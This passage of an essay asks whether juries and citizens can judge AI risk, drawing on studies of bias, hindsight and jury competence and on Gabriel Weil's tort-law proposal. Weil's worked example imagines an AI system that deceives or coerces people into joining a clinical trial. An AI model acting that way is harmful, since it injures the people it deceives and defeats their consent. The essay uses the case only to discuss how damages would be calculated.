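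Time could even make things worse if the parties used it to take opposite sides. People engage in motivated reasoning when they judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed this in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) with 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about one study that found the death penalty deterred murder and one that found it did not. The researchers swapped the studies' methods between students, so neither conclusion had better evidence overall. The students found the study they agreed with more convincing and saw more faults in the other. On average, they said their original views had grown stronger.

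The usual remedy for poor judgment by juries is to teach them more science, but a study by Kahan and colleagues (2012) gives reason to doubt that this would work on a partisan issue. For *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, they surveyed about 1,500 American adults. Egalitarians worried more about climate change than individualists did, and the gap was widest among people who knew the most science and were best with numbers. If people disagreed because some of them did not understand climate change, this group should have disagreed the least. A survey cannot prove, however, that learning science caused the wider gap.

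Someone who learns to recognise confounds may look for them only in studies whose results she dislikes. She would then spot a flaw that experimenters had planted in a study on an unfamiliar subject, but still judge AI research poorly if her party had taken a position on AI. Somin compares such people to sports fans, who can know a lot about the game and still judge fouls unfairly. The bias does these voters no harm, because one person's vote will not change the result of an election.

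Jurors have some protection, since most have never heard of either party to the case and have no team to support. It isn't complete. Somin cites a study by the economist Scott Wentland in which juries awarded more in places with more Democrats. An increase of one standard deviation in the Democratic share went with an extra $238,000 in damages on average. (Places that vote differently may also produce different lawsuits, so politics may not explain all of this.)

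Deliberation can strengthen a bias that the members of a group share. An assembly can guard against this by balancing its members' politics, as the Swiss organisers did. However, Somin cites evidence that people in mixed groups sometimes become more fixed in their views too. A balanced assembly is most useful if it meets before the parties have taken sides on the issue. After that, its members will already have positions to defend, and voters will have a reason to reject its report if it favours the other party.

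### A past injury and a forecast

Even under perfect conditions, citizens judging AI risk would face a different kind of question from the one jurors face. Hardeman's jurors had to explain a past illness, and they had studies of other glyphosate users. Nobody can compare worlds with advanced AI to worlds without it. Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence of whom to trust, but no expert has a record of predicting whether machines more capable than people will escape human control. Experts do have records on smaller questions, such as how quickly AI would improve. Someone who foresaw rapid progress deserves some extra trust about what comes next, although forecasting what a system will be able to do is different from forecasting what it will do.

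The burden of proof is different too. Hardeman's jurors had to decide whether his claim was more likely true than not, but a danger can justify precautions while remaining very unlikely. Learned Hand, who had doubted in 1901 that jurors could choose between experts, later became a judge and proposed a formula for such cases. A person is negligent if he fails to take a precaution that costs less than

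P × L

where P is the chance of an accident and L is the loss it would cause.

Citizens' task could be easier when a policy is worth supporting on either expert's estimate of the risk. Suppose a set of safety rules would cost $1 trillion and remove a risk of human extinction. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, the rules are worth having if the risk is above about 0.03 percent. Two experts who put the risk at 5 percent and 0.1 percent disagree by a factor of 50, but on these figures both have reason to support the rules. Citizens would not have to decide which expert is right, though they would still have to decide whether the rules would work and how much weight to give an expert who thinks the risk is practically zero.

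However, the formula also makes the decision depend on small probabilities and enormous losses, and there is some evidence that people handle these badly.

### Jurors as managers of risk

Reid Hastie, a psychologist, and Kip Viscusi, an economist, argue in *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998) that courts should not ask juries to manage risk. They had 277 members of the public and 95 judges read about a railroad that federal safety officials had ordered to stop using a dangerous stretch of track until it made repairs. Some participants decided whether to keep the order in force. Others learned that the trains had legally kept running and that one had derailed and polluted a river, then decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages for recklessness, on top of compensation.

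| | Before any accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public who decided against the railroad | 33% | 67% |
| Judges who decided against the railroad | 15% | 25% |
| Public's average estimate of the chance of a serious accident | 34% | 59% |
| Judges' average estimate | 20% | 36% |

Everyone was supposed to estimate the chance as it stood before the accident, so Hastie and Viscusi attribute the higher estimates made afterwards to hindsight bias. They describe an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski in which 24 percent of students thought a city should hire a bridge operator as a precaution against flooding, but once an accident had happened, 57 percent called the city negligent for not hiring one. Telling the students about hindsight bias made no appreciable difference, so a simple warning may not prevent it.

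The public also seemed to ignore the size of the loss. One group read that the derailment had done $24 million of damage, and another read that it had done $240,000. The repairs would have cost $2.3 million. By Hand's formula, they were worth making in the first version if the chance of an accident was above 9.6 percent. In the second, they were not worth making even if an accident was certain, because they would have cost almost ten times the damage. Yet 68 percent of the first group and 66 percent of the second decided against the railroad. Each person saw only one damage figure and had nothing to compare it with, so the result may exaggerate the problem. It is still a bad sign for citizens judging AI risk, who must distinguish a risk of a thousand deaths from a risk of a billion.

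Exxon paid for some of this research while it was facing $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argues that this is a reason to examine the work closely but not to dismiss it. He found that the two groups had read different facts. Only the people deciding before the accident learned that most derailments do little damage and that a train of about a hundred cars usually carried at most one car of detergent, the cargo that could poison the river. Those deciding afterwards learned instead that the railroad had already been found negligent. These differences might have led them to judge the railroad more harshly even without hindsight bias.

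Lempert also found that the researchers had told only some members of the public to answer as jurors. Those people's estimates of the chance of an accident rose 19 points, from 37 to 56 percent. The judges' estimates rose 16 points, so the judges were hardly better on this measure.

Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, reply that judges and the public read the same two versions, so flaws in the wording cannot explain why the public's verdicts shifted more. That is a fair answer about the verdicts, but the gap in the probability estimates is still small. They concede that their participants did not deliberate, but cite other research in which discussion did not cure hindsight bias. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book on about twenty experiments by a team that included Hastie and Viscusi. The team found that punitive awards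 became both larger and more variable when people deliberated as juries.

Despite his criticisms, Lempert agrees that juries are probably not good at managing risk. Even professionals find it difficult, and a trial about one accident does not provide the information they would want.

Citizens judging AI risk in advance would not be subject to hindsight bias. They are in the same position as the people who decided whether to keep trains off the fictional railroad's track. Those people were about twice as likely as judges to keep the trains off, but because the railroad was fictional, nobody can say which group estimated the danger better.

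Other biases affect how people judge risks in advance. According to Hastie and Viscusi, people overreact to risks that are new, well publicised or beyond their control. They also dislike vague risks, and would rather face a known 2 in 1,000 chance of harm than equal odds that the chance is 1 or 3 in 1,000, although both average 2 in 1,000. These biases would lead people to exaggerate the dangers of AI. But people also tend to neglect risks that nobody has described to them, and a system more capable than its designers might fail in ways that nobody has thought of. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary people are more likely to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

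### A proposal that would need jurors to estimate catastrophe

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed giving real jurors a version of this task. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that the law cannot make an AI company pay for a catastrophe after it happens, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer exist. He would make the company pay beforehand, when its AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse. Jurors would then add punitive damages for the catastrophe that was risked.

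His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Suppose the jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to $100,000 for the harm suffered.

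The full formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One victim's punitive damages are

N × (Cp / Ct) × (Ep / Ea)

N is the expected cost of harms too large for anyone to pay for, which is $2 billion in the example. Cp/Ct is the victim's share of the harm that the company can pay for, here 1/100. Ep is how much precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and Ea is the average of Ep over all the injuries. If preventing the deception would have reduced the risk only half as much as preventing the average injury, the victim would receive $10 million instead of $20 million.

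Jurors often estimate ordinary losses, but they have never had to estimate the other quantities. N must reflect what a reasonable company would have thought when it released the system, but the jurors would know that the system had since failed, like the people who read about the derailment. Weil hopes safety researchers will develop tests to help jurors, such as measuring whether a system can carry out a particular kind of attack and how likely it would be to try. He expects each side to call its own experts on the results, so jurors would still have to choose between experts.

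In Filan's interview, Weil says that juries need not be precise. Companies decide how careful to be based on what they expect to pay, so juries' overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out. That is doubtful when the errors are as large as experts' disagreements about AI. Suppose N is really $2 billion, and half of juries estimate it ten times too high while the other half estimate it ten times too low. They would award $20 billion or $0.2 billion, averaging $10.1 billion, about five times the right amount.

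Weil has a better answer to the objection that jurors would know too little. Any policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, and regulators would have to make theirs before seeing how a system fails. Lempert similarly argued that people who know about an accident can often estimate the danger more accurately than people who don't. But jurors would find it hard to use the failure as evidence of what the company should have known without concluding that it should have foreseen everything.

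The proposal could also discourage the research it depends on. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They made their worst errors when a large loss was unlikely, and they penalised companies for weighing the cost of safety against the reduction in risk. An AI company that expected to be penalised in this way might avoid testing its models for catastrophic risks, or at least avoid writing down the results.

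No American jury will do this soon. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his plan, notes that no court has based them on harm that never happened. In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge would not let an expert tell jurors that AI could be catastrophic. Legislators could change the rules on damages, and Weil was still making the case for it in a talk at Harvard Law School in February 2026.

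### Better-informed citizens or fewer voters

People have drawn opposite political lessons from juries. *Citizen Comprehension of Difficult Issues* (Cecil, Hans and Wiggins, 1991) gives a hopeful account. It reports that judges and jurors generally think well of how juries handle complex cases, and that although individual jurors vary in ability, the more knowledgeable ones guide the rest. It also reviews ways to help jurors with difficult decisions. On this reading, ordinary people can cope with hard questions with help, and a government that wanted their judgment on AI should give them good hearings instead of leaving everything to specialists.

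Praise from jurors and judges is weak evidence, since both have reasons to think well of a system they are part of. The claim about knowledgeable jurors matters more, and later evidence on it is mixed. Diamond's team found that the Arizona jurors who seemed to understand the evidence best had more influence. But Somin points out that jurors with relevant expertise, such as nurses in medical cases, had no more influence on the outcome than others and were unusually likely to be lone dissenters. Both findings may be right, because knowing the subject differs from understanding the evidence. An assembly on AI could not assume that other members would or should listen to a software engineer.

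The philosopher Jason Brennan uses juries to argue for epistocracy. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, one that reasons irrationally and one that convicts a defendant out of prejudice. In the version given by Practical Ethics' *Who Should be Allowed to Vote?*, the prejudiced jury convicts her because she is Romanian. Brennan argues that nobody should have to accept those verdicts. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he bases this on a competence principle, which requires competent and reasonable people to make high-stakes decisions in a competent and reasonable way when the state imposes those decisions by force. He applies the principle to elections because they also have high stakes and governments impose the results on everyone. He concludes that universal suffrage is unjust, and that restricting the vote might be less unjust.

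Practical Ethics explains that a defendant convicted by an incompetent jury could still object even if 99 percent of juries did their job properly. For the same reason, replying that most voters are sensible would not help.

But courts rely mainly on the trial itself to make jurors competent, rather than on excluding incompetent people as Brennan's conclusion requires. They screen the experts, have lawyers question them and make the jurors talk to each other. They do remove jurors who are biased or have a stake in the case, but they rarely ask whether jurors understand statistics. If citizens have the same right to a competent electorate as defendants have to a competent jury, the comparison supports improving how citizens hear evidence at least as well as it supports restricting who can vote. Replacing a bad jury is also much easier and less dangerous than deciding which of millions of adults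 may vote, because whoever writes the test for voters can use it to keep power.

A test of competence about AI would be especially hard to write. Many of the people who know most about the technology work for the companies that sell it, so giving them more votes would increase the influence of those with the most to gain. It also would not settle the question, because these experts disagree about the risk.
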